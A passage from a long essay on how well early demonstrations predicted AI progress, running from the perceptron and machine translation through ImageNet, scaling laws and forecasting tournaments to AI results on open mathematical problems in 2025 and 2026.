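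The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence." A few days later, the newspaper attributed more specific forecasts to Rosenblatt in an article whose headline Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* gives as "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself." He expected later perceptrons to recognize people and call out their names. With one more step, which he admitted was difficult, they would hear speech in one language and instantly translate it into another.

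Olazaran thinks historians have made too much of these claims. He sees the story that Rosenblatt provoked a justified backlash by exaggerating as partly a product of the dispute, whose winners wrote the history. Rosenblatt complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds," and the Navy's program manager said a government office had to publicize its work to keep public support. In his technical writing, Rosenblatt was also frank about the machine's failings. But reporters did not invent all the excitement, since Rosenblatt wrote in 1959 that this was the first machine "capable of having original ideas."

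### What Minsky and Papert proved

The learning rule fails on some tasks because no set of weights can solve them. Suppose a unit with two sensors should fire only when exactly one of them is lit. It must stay silent when both are dark, so its threshold θ must be above 0. Each sensor alone must make it fire, so both weights must be at least θ. When both sensors are lit, the total is then at least 2θ, which is above the threshold, so the unit fires when it should stay silent.

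Adding an association unit that detects when both sensors are lit solves this small problem. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out how the number of connections needed for such remedies grows with the size of the retina. To decide whether the number of lit points on a retina is odd or even, a perceptron needs at least one association unit connected to every point. An association unit in the Mark I could receive at most 40 connections from the 400 sensors, so the machine could not have learned this task with any amount of training. Minsky and Papert also proved that to determine whether a figure is all in one piece, a perceptron needs at least one unit connected to a number of points that grows without limit as the retina grows.

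These results apply to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Nobody then had an effective way to train several layers. Minsky and Papert judged, but did not prove, that extending perceptrons to several layers would be "sterile." Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that people came to read the proofs as ruling out all further progress with neural networks, and that they did so because a rival approach, which programmed computers to manipulate symbols, was becoming established in AI. Papert later acknowledged some hostility behind the work and said that he and Minsky had wanted to stop money and effort from going to neural networks. This rivalry doesn't weaken the proofs, which are still correct, but it may help explain why people applied them to networks they didn't cover.

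The book also came too late to have caused the decline by itself. Minsky had been making the same arguments at conferences for years. By the mid-1960s one group in California was leaving neural networks for robotics, and another was applying its methods to antennas and filters.

### Why neither demonstration extended

In both cases the makers had chosen a task that suited the method. In the Georgetown sentences, the program could settle every choice by checking the dictionary entry for a neighboring word. The perceptron sorted pictures by how much they overlapped on its retina, and squares on the left overlap with one another. It did not register that a square on the left and a square on the right were the same shape. If the Navy had shown it squares and triangles of about the same size, scattered over both sides, it could not have told them apart.

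Narrowing a task is a normal way to begin, and Dostert was open about the 250 words. But the audience had no measurement of how performance changed as the task grew. The Georgetown team could have doubled the vocabulary and counted the new rules, or let a visitor compose sentences from the words already in the dictionary. Rosenblatt's team could have tried triangles on the same computer that week. Any of these tests would have taken little effort, and reporters would have learned more from it than from another success on the original task.

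Refusing such a test is also informative. At a conference in England in 1961, a group led by Ariadne Lukjanow, who had recently left Georgetown, showed excellent machine translations from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The group rejected every request to try other Russian texts. Hutchins considers this a clear case of deception, but he does not say the same of the 1954 demonstration.

Rosenblatt soon investigated how the perceptron would handle harder tasks. In a 1962 book, he wrote that a perceptron needed a separate set of association units for every possible scene, which made it far too large for complicated surroundings. He listed 15 unsolved problems and called two of them (separating a figure from its background and recognizing abstract relations) the "most baffling." The book gave readers a better basis for judging the perceptron than the 1958 newspapers had, seven years before *Perceptrons*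 appeared.

### The destination, the date and the route

Someone scoring these forecasts in 1966 would have called both demonstrations overrated, with good evidence. The enthusiasts look better today, because computers now translate text and speech between many languages and recognize faces, using neural networks that learned from examples and are vastly larger than the Mark I's. The Navy's other predictions are harder to score, particularly the one about consciousness.

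Dostert was therefore right that computers would translate well, but wrong by decades about when. He was also wrong about the method, because good machine translation did not come from adding codes to a dictionary by hand. His demonstration was evidence that a computer could handle language at all, which was worth knowing in 1954, but it provided very little evidence about how to translate well.

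Rosenblatt chose a better route. Modern networks also learn by adjusting weights to reduce errors, although they have many layers of them. Olazaran traces back-propagation, the method that revived the field in the 1980s, to a rule that Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960, the same year as Rosenblatt's. Their rule makes bigger corrections for bigger errors instead of always correcting by the same amount. The proofs about perceptrons were sound, but someone who concluded in 1969 that machines would never learn to see or translate was dismissing something important.

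It is less clear that the dismissal delayed progress much. The Mark I's weights were motor-driven dials, and 512 of them filled a room. Rosenblatt called this hardware intolerable for very large systems. In a comment on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader argues similarly that in later decades special circuits for neural networks would have been possible but unaffordable, since early computers were built with as little silicon as possible. With steady funding, researchers might have found ways to train networks with several layers earlier than they did, but they would still have had to wait for cheap computing.

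Victor Yngve, who worked on machine translation at MIT, made one of the best forecasts, though he agreed with the pessimists about existing systems. He told ALPAC that they served no useful purpose unless people corrected the output, but he was convinced that fully automatic translation would someday be feasible and economical. He wrote that it required basic knowledge nobody had, and that "it is anybody's guess" how soon anyone would find it. If it proved possible at all, he expected rapid advances in computers to make it affordable.

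## Neural networks that improved with scale, 2012 to 2025

Most computer vision specialists had not expected networks that learn by adjusting weights, as Rosenblatt's perceptron did, to recognize objects in ordinary photographs. A network that did so in 2012 changed their minds, 23 years after a very similar network had learned to read handwriting.

### Reading zip codes in 1989

The perceptron could not recognize the same shape in two different places. A *convolutional network* can, because groups of units in its first layer share one set of weights. Each unit in a group takes input from a different small patch of the image, so once the network learns to detect a pen stroke in one corner, it can detect that stroke anywhere. Later layers combine these detections into larger shapes. Back-propagation trains all the layers together by working backward from each error to calculate how every weight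 should change.

*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a neural network trained on digits from mail handled by the Buffalo, New York, post office. Many of its 98,442 connections shared weights, so it had only 2,578 separate weights to learn. After three days of training on a workstation, it misread 3.4% of 2,707 new digits. It correctly read all 700 printed digits in that set, so its error rate on the handwritten ones was about 4.6%.

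This was a much better test than the Georgetown sentences, because nobody had picked the digits to suit the program, and some were ambiguous even to people. The task was still narrow, with ten categories and digits that other software had already separated. The team noted that the method had worked on a larger problem "far better than one would expect" from earlier results on small artificial problems.

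Banks later used the technology to process checks. A system designed by Yann LeCun at one point read more than 10% of all checks deposited in the United States, according to a book quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. People therefore recognized the demonstration's value for reading digits, but they doubted that it would extend to photographs. When LeCun and others tried larger and more complicated images, the results were poor.

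### Out of fashion

By 2008 many researchers had moved from neural networks to other methods, such as support vector machines, which look for the best boundary between categories. In computer vision, people wrote formulas that summarized the edges and textures in a picture, and the machine learned only to sort the summaries. Around 2012 the field's leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, say the reviewers rejected it because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They were on the winning side of this dispute, but if their account is right, the reviewers objected to the method rather than its performance.

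The doubters had better reasons than their eventual defeat suggests. A network that LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000 weights, and the one that succeeded in 2012 had 60 million. No chip of the early 1990s could have trained the larger network, and nobody then had enough labeled pictures. Krizhevsky and colleagues agree that deep networks (those with many layers) had needed far more data and computing power. For most of those years, the doubters were right that no neural network anyone could build would recognize objects in photographs, but they were wrong to conclude that larger ones would fail too.

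### Contest wins before ImageNet

Evidence against that conclusion was available by 2010. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games, do many simple calculations at once, as training a network requires. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a history by Jürgen Schmidhuber, reports that his laboratory in Switzerland used GPUs to train an ordinary deep network up to 50 times faster than before. The network set a record of 0.35% error on a standard collection of handwritten digits. The training method was decades old, so Schmidhuber inferred that hardware now mattered more than new algorithms.

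In 2011 the laboratory entered convolutional networks in a traffic-sign contest. In the final, the networks misclassified 0.56% of the signs, about half the human error rate and a sixth of the rate for the best method that didn't use neural networks. The same group had led the qualifying round only narrowly, with an error rate of 1.02% against 1.03% for the next team. The final result is more trustworthy because teams in the qualifying round could submit repeatedly and learn about the test from their scores, which the final didn't allow.

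Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, count four computer vision contests that Schmidhuber's team won with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012. None of these wins changed the field much. One contest was on recognizing traffic signs, which a vision researcher could reasonably have seen as an easy case, since designers make signs simple and distinct, and the contest images were only 48 pixels square. Schmidhuber calls the task highly restricted and says children were still much better at recognizing things in general. But the wins should have persuaded more people to try the method on harder images, and almost nobody in the main contest for photographs did.

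### ImageNet

That contest used ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labeled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her students began assembling at Princeton in 2007. A mentor told Li she had taken the idea "way too far." Jia Deng, who led the work with her, recalled critics asking why anyone would try to recognize thousands of kinds of objects when programs couldn't recognize even one well. A conference accepted their paper in 2009, but as a poster rather than a talk.

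To attract interest, Li's group started an annual competition in 2010. Teams received about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and then labeled new ones. From 2011 on, the organizers kept the correct labels for the new photographs secret. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its *top-5 error rate* was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists the results.

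| Year | Winner's error | Runner-up's error | Winner's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 33.6% | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 31.0% | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 26.2% | Deep convolutional network |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 13.0% | Deep convolutional networks |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 7.3% | Deep convolutional network |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built the 2012 winner, now known as AlexNet. It was the only deep network in the competition. People often quote its error as 15.3%, but that version had trained on extra ImageNet pictures, so 16.4% is fairer to compare with the runner-up's 26.2%. The runner-up did slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The organizers had changed some categories, so the two years aren't exactly comparable, but the established methods seem to have stopped improving.

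AlexNet had much the same design as LeCun's networks of the 1990s, with a thousand times as many weights. Krizhevsky trained it in five or six days on two GPUs sold for gaming. His team also tested smaller versions. One with half as many feature detectors in each convolutional layer, trained on one GPU, had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points higher, and removing any convolutional layer made the results worse. The team wrote that its results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets." Anyone could test this forecast, and it came with a small measurement of how performance changed with size, which neither the Georgetown team nor Rosenblatt's had offered the press in the 1950s.

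### How fast the field switched, and why

Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, at first didn't believe that a neural network had won its 2012 competition, because she and most of her colleagues considered neural networks obsolete. When Alex Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence that October, Yann LeCun stood up and called it a turning point and proof that neural networks worked. Within months, Google paid $44 million for the new company Krizhevsky had formed with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton.

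Most other researchers switched to deep convolutional networks within a year. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used them, and that almost every team did in 2014. The 2013 contest was also a large replication. The Toronto team had published its code, and nine teams beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4%. A group at Oxford cut its error rate from 27.0% to 15.2% in one year. The winning error rate fell to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), compared with about 5% for a trained person.

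The shared public test made this quick acceptance possible. Everyone had trained on the same pictures, and the Toronto group could not have chosen test pictures that suited AlexNet. The same results table included the best rival methods, entered by people who had every reason to make them work. Skeptics therefore did not need to repeat the experiment or trust the Toronto group to accept that AlexNet's lead was real.

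A fair test wasn't enough by itself, since the traffic-sign contest had also been fair. ImageNet had 1,000 categories, from bananas to breeds of dog, while its predecessor, the PASCAL contest, had 20. A method that could handle 1,000 categories was much more likely to handle others. Vision researchers already considered ordinary photographs their main problem, and they had seen from two years of results how slowly they were progressing.

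Dotan and Milli object that ImageNet measured accuracy when data and computing power are plentiful, conditions that suit deep networks, and that success there led researchers to prefer such tests. A hospital with 200 scans, or a laboratory that can't afford GPUs, might rank the methods differently. They also quote a 2019 paper's observation that nobody had systematically tested whether doing well on ImageNet meant doing well on other vision tasks. These are good reasons not to call one method best for every purpose, but they give little support to the view that AlexNet was a fluke, because deep networks' advantage grew as researchers used more data and computing power.

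### GPT-2 and GPT-3

The next argument over scale concerned language. The AI company OpenAI trained a series of networks called GPT to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in text taken mostly from the web. GPT-2, announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion weights. Given two sentences about scientists discovering unicorns in the Andes, it continued them as a fluent and fairly consistent news story, though OpenAI disclosed that this had taken ten tries.

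GPT-2's scores on standard tasks were less impressive. When prompted to summarize news articles, it barely outperformed a program that picked three sentences at random. Its translations from French scored 11.5 on a common scale, against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without paired translations. Yet nobody had trained it to translate, and OpenAI's researchers had tried to remove pages in other languages from its training text. They had also trained three smaller versions, and performance generally rose with size.

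GPT-3, released in 2020, used nearly the same design with 175 billion weights. It could often do a new task when its prompt included a few examples, with no change to its weights. Given examples, it got all two-digit sums right, about 80% of three-digit sums, and only about a quarter of four-digit sums. The next-largest version, with 13 billion weights, got only about half of the two-digit sums right.

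Some people saw these models as part of a trend. The computer scientist Rich Sutton had argued in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that general methods that exploit more computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge in chess, speech recognition and vision. In 2020 the independent writer Gwern Branwen applied this argument to GPT-3 in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He pointed out that the model was still cheap compared with other large scientific projects and that its improvement with size had not leveled off, and he concluded that much more capable successors were likely.

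Others thought GPT-3 was an impressive curiosity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a set of its failures in August 2020. In one, the prompt describes a thirsty person adding a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 writes that the person drinks it and dies. They argued that such a system learns how words go together without learning about the things they describe, and that more text would improve its imitation of language without giving it understanding. LeCun, whose own method had succeeded at scale in 2012, compared enlarging language models to trying to reach the moon by building higher-flying airplanes.

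Marcus and Davis were right that nobody could rely on GPT-3. But the dispute was about whether larger models would fail less, and one model's failures don't show that. Giving the same prompts to GPT-2 and to several sizes of GPT-3 would have been more informative. Supporters of scaling had such comparisons, though mostly on standard tests rather than on the kind of reasoning Marcus and Davis had in mind.

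### Scaling laws

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to measurements, for how a network's errors fall as it gets larger or trains on more data. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, published several for language models. The one for size is

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

where N is the number of weights, not counting those that merely encode the vocabulary. L is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of 0. Because the exponent is so small, ten times as many weights multiply the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84.

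| Weights | Loss from the formula | Typical probability given to the actual next token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.83 | 6% |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9% |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 19% |

The last column is e^−L, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens. Each step in the table is a tenfold increase, so each improvement requires far more growth than the one before. A reader could also take this as a reason for pessimism.

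Kaplan's team fitted this formula to networks with up to about 1.5 billion weights. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many, so it tested whether the formula held far beyond that range. OpenAI found that loss kept falling as computing power grew, close to the line fitted to the smaller models. Unlike Dostert in 1954, Kaplan's team had measured networks of many sizes before anyone extrapolated.

The formula can't hold forever, because it allows the loss to approach zero, and nobody can predict all text perfectly. In 2022 a group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted a formula in which the loss can't fall below a minimum greater than zero. The group also found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text used to train them.

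The other limit, which matters more for judging demonstrations, is that a scaling law predicts loss, and loss has no simple relationship to the abilities people care about. The formula doesn't show that a model will master two-digit addition between 13 billion and 175 billion weights. A person could accept the law in 2020 and still not know whether the next model would write working programs or solve competition problems.

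### What language researchers believed in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of natural language processing researchers conducted in May and June 2022. A large majority rejected the statement that scaling up existing techniques, with the resources that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field. When asked to guess how their colleagues would answer, respondents greatly overestimated how many agreed with the statement.

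This wasn't a dismissal of language models. The statement was so extreme that one important unsolved problem would make it false, and someone could reject it while expecting rapid progress. Narrow majorities of the same respondents said that recent large models were significant steps toward artificial general intelligence. The 327 researchers in the analysis were only about 5% of those eligible, and Americans were overrepresented. The survey is good evidence that the field was divided. Some of its questions were about the future, such as whether funding and jobs would fall by half within ten years, but none were about how well language models would score on particular tests by a given date.

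### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute did collect such forecasts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and biology. The others were *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, cautions that this record comes mainly from short-range questions about politics and economics, and that there is little evidence on whether the skill carries over to technical fields.

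The participants debated in teams, explained their reasoning and could win prizes for it. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Three concerned benchmarks for language models: MATH, problems from school mathematics competitions; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law and medicine; and QuALITY, questions about long passages of text. Another was when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

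| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected less progress than occurred, and the superforecasters expected the least. A single 2.3% event proves little, because such events should happen about once in 43 times. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' chance of seeing all four would have been

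0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about 1 in 32,000, compared with about 1 in 500 for the experts. But the outcomes were far from independent, since the same improvements in language models lay behind most of them. The results are better seen as one large surprise than as four. That is still evidence of a serious underestimate, particularly for the superforecasters, although one surprise can't establish that they are generally worse at forecasting technology.

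The participants considered the argument from scale but mostly gave the evidence for it too little weight. According to Hadshar, some teams wrote that scaling laws might hold and that recent progress had been faster than predicted. Others replied that the laws might fail, so that AI would need new breakthroughs, and that people had a poor record of forecasting advanced AI. The last point was true, but it is a reason for wide uncertainty in both directions, not for low probabilities of fast progress.

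Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple programs, one that extended the current trend and one that assumed no change. The institute says this was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. So the programs' good overall scores don't show that either would have predicted the AI results. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the program that extended the trend.

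It is hard to attribute the AI forecasts to a general suspicion of new technology, because forecasters in the same tournament were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 320,000 tonnes that year, about 32 times the actual 10,000. Domain experts were even more optimistic, forecasting $3.50 and 600,000 tonnes. On all six questions, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

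## AI and open mathematical problems, 2025 to 2026

The Olympiad problems that AI systems solved in July 2025 had known answers. Solving an open problem, which nobody has solved before, adds something to mathematics. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that a model had solved ten open problems. The announcement was false, but by May 2026 AI had disproved an important conjecture, and in November 2026 a mathematician working with AI proved the most famous conjecture in mathematics.

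### Ten Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often offering a small cash prize for a solution. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website and marking each as open or solved. Bloom had cataloged nearly 1,000 by August 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

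That October Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced on the social network X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made partial progress on another 11. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Bloom immediately called it "a dramatic misinterpretation," the technology news site The Decoder reported. On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found published solutions he had missed. "Found solutions" describes that accurately enough, but most readers took it to mean that the model had worked them out. The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

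Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing." Yann LeCun, then at Meta, joked that OpenAI had fallen for its own hype. Their criticism was fair, though both worked for competitors. The Decoder wrote that the incident added to an impression of OpenAI as careless and under pressure, in a field already full of hype.

It takes another step to conclude that AI was nowhere near solving open problems, and the blunder gave little support for that. How much it should have counted depends on how likely such a blunder was in each case:

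odds that AI was close, afterward = odds before × P(blunder | close) / P(blunder | far off)

A company eager for good news could misdescribe a literature search whether or not its models were close to solving open problems, so the likelihood ratio is near 1 and the odds barely change. The ratio could be a little below 1, because a company with a real solution would probably have announced that instead, or a little above 1, because people only bother to try a model on open problems once it is fairly good at mathematics. The blunder did make OpenAI's next announcement less credible, and reasonably so, if that announcement rested on the company's word alone.

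### What a careful reader could have known

The literature search was itself an achievement, because old solutions are hard to find when papers use different terms for the same thing. GPT-5 found some that the person who kept the list had not.

There was also better evidence, unrelated to Weil's post. A Google DeepMind system had reached silver-medal level on the 2024 Olympiad problems, and in 2025 several systems solved five of that year's six. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that few mathematicians had expected this so soon. The Olympiad results didn't show that AI could do research, but some mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began to experiment with them. DeepMind had also announced AlphaEvolve, which had improved the best known constructions for a few open problems.

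Computers could check some of this work. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. Lean FRO, the organization that develops it, records that Erdős Problem 707 was resolved in October 2025, the month of Weil's post, with a Lean proof written by an AI system. This was better evidence that AI could write checkable proofs than that it could discover them, because the idea for a proof written in Lean can come from someone else.

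Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the best-known living mathematicians, spoke of "isolated examples of progress" on hard questions. He thought AI's most immediate use was in tedious jobs such as searching the literature. His remarks described AI's abilities in October 2025 well, but people could easily mistake them for a prediction of what it would do later.

A careful reader could have concluded that no AI system had yet solved a well-known open problem by itself, that the systems were improving quickly at contest mathematics, and that they might well solve some obscure open problems soon. The reader should have been very uncertain about famous problems. Nothing published by then pointed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 13 months, and anyone who now finds it obvious is probably showing the hindsight bias that Fischhoff measured. But the reader could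 have decided in advance that a computer-checked AI solution to a listed problem, with no earlier solution that anyone could find, would settle the narrower question of whether AI could solve obscure open problems.

### The first new solutions

In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price, who had left college without a degree, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. Early on Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333 on the Erdős problems site and said he believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder.

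On January 4, 2026, ten days after that mistake, the pair had a solution to Problem 728, which asks when certain numbers divide others. Nobody could find an earlier solution, and a separate AI tool confirmed that the pair's logic was valid.

Their method also shows how much elicitation matters. GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make each problem seem easier than it was. Price also gave every solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check and repeated this until the result looked sound. A tester who had simply asked the model to solve an unsolved problem would probably have recorded a failure.

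About 100 Erdős problems moved to "solved" between October and February, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. Bloom's site had recorded 111 such changes in the previous 20 months, so the rate had roughly quadrupled. But most of the new entries came from literature searches, and only a few (at least two) were original AI proofs. Counting them all as AI discoveries would have repeated Weil's mistake on a larger scale.

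Mathematicians still disagreed when they looked at the same results. That month, researchers tried AI systems on ten research problems in a test called First Proof. Scientific American reported that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto had expected two or three clearly correct answers from public models, and that the outcome roughly matched this. Barreto thought the models "seem to have struggled." Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at Sorbonne University, said he had heard from colleagues who were in shock. They disagreed partly because they had expected different things. Litt had earlier told Epoch AI, a research group, that an Olympiad gold medal was a good baseline for what the systems could do.

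### The unit distance problem

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced a result on a well-known problem. Erdős had asked in 1946 how to place points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart.

A hundred points in a row, each one unit from the next, give 99 pairs one unit apart, and a 10-by-10 grid with the same spacing gives 180. Shrinking the grid until five steps equal one unit gives more pairs. Points five steps apart in a row or column are then one unit apart, and so are points three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5².

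| Arrangement of 100 points | Pairs exactly one unit apart |
|---|---|
| A row | 99 |
| A grid with one step per unit | 180 |
| The same grid with five steps per unit | 268 |

In a large grid, a point can have 12 partners at this distance instead of four. Other distances allow more, and Erdős showed that with the best choice of distance, the number of partners per point grows without limit as the grid grows, though extremely slowly. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More exactly, for any positive ε, however small, the number of pairs among n points should stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

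Most mathematicians believed Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, but an unreleased OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed his proposed limit. People soon improved the construction, and one version gives more than n^1.014 pairs for infinitely many values of n. For a million points, that formula gives only about 1.2 million pairs, fewer than a good grid. But the conjecture concerns what happens as n grows without bound, and n^1.014 eventually exceeds the grid's count.

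OpenAI had prepared this announcement much better than Weil's. Nine mathematicians confirmed the proof in a companion paper and gave a simpler version. One of them, Tim Gowers of Cambridge, wrote that he would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation," and that no earlier AI proof had come close. Another, Jacob Tsimerman of Toronto, called it "a really impressive piece of work." In July Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, and announced the same day that he was leaving academia to join OpenAI.

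A week later, four mathematicians adapted the method to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder. One of them was Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI in October. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems over his career, stopped working on them. He told Quanta Magazine, "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore."

### From suspicion to protest

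Some mathematicians remained suspicious of the companies after the unit distance result. On June 2 a group of them published the Leiden Declaration, a set of principles for AI in mathematics. According to The Next Web, it told policymakers "Don't believe the hype," because technology companies have a commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. That incentive is real, and the October claim is a good example of its effect. But companies also gain from announcing true results, so knowing about the incentive isn't enough to decide which announcements to believe.

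On August 1 OpenAI published ten more results from a model called Astra. Finding them took about $2,000 of computing at OpenAI's prices, according to a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Every result came with a proof that a computer could check, as Slashdot noted, so readers didn't have to rely on OpenAI's claim that the results were correct.

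A larger result followed on September 8. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow can develop a point where the speed becomes infinite. About 10,000 copies of an OpenAI model, working together for 88 hours, showed that it can, and another model wrote the proof in Lean. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relied heavily on a strategy devised by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Martínez-Zoroa said that AI had not suited his way of working until fairly recently. "I'll have to adapt, clearly," he added. A rival team that had solved related problems suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from its unpublished work, which led to a bitter argument about credit in which both sides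 assumed that the AI's result was worth claiming.

Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal issued a joint statement, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted in the first sentence that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics," but they objected to how the companies were using this ability. They wrote that solving a famous problem is only a proxy for understanding, and that it used to be a reliable one because a solution required new ideas, which other people then studied and simplified. Companies that solve problems as a benchmark rush to publish and often fail to explain the methods or credit earlier work. Tao had also warned that good problems could run out. He compared this to a country surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water, since anyone can invent endless new problems but few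 of them teach anything (Tao, 2026).

Tao had recommended AI mainly for tedious tasks 11 months earlier. Another signatory, Peter Scholze, had endorsed the Leiden Declaration and said he did his own mathematics without AI. The signatories' agreement that the models could solve major problems is strong evidence, because people who dislike a development have little reason to exaggerate it. Over 7,000 people had signed within about a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), a page on a website where mathematicians discuss AI. Gowers declined to sign. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the objections would not hold up over time, because what counts as understanding has changed before, for example when mathematicians accepted proofs too long for one person to absorb.

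On October 6 OpenAI released 372 more results. "I am stunned," wrote Roman Sauer, who found one of his favorite tricks in the solutions to two problems he considered as far apart as possible. Tim Santens had thought one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction." Both reactions appear in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the results but thought anyone who dwelt on this misunderstood how mathematics progresses.

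### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, which only 1 and the number itself divide, become rarer as numbers get larger. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are below any number x. Below one million it gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498, so it misses by about 130. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the miss is always small. For x above 2,657, it is less than

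√x × ln(x) / 8π

which is about 550 when x is a million. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of a function, now called the zeta function, that equals zero at infinitely many points. It says that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line.

In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of the company's model Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the result AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes, but said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than it had been a week before. The second claim was defensible, since proving that more zeros lie on the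 line doesn't prove that they all do, but it was a poor guide to what Claude might do next.

On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no written paper. The next day the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its library of checked mathematics, certified that the proof was correct.

### Why checking took a day

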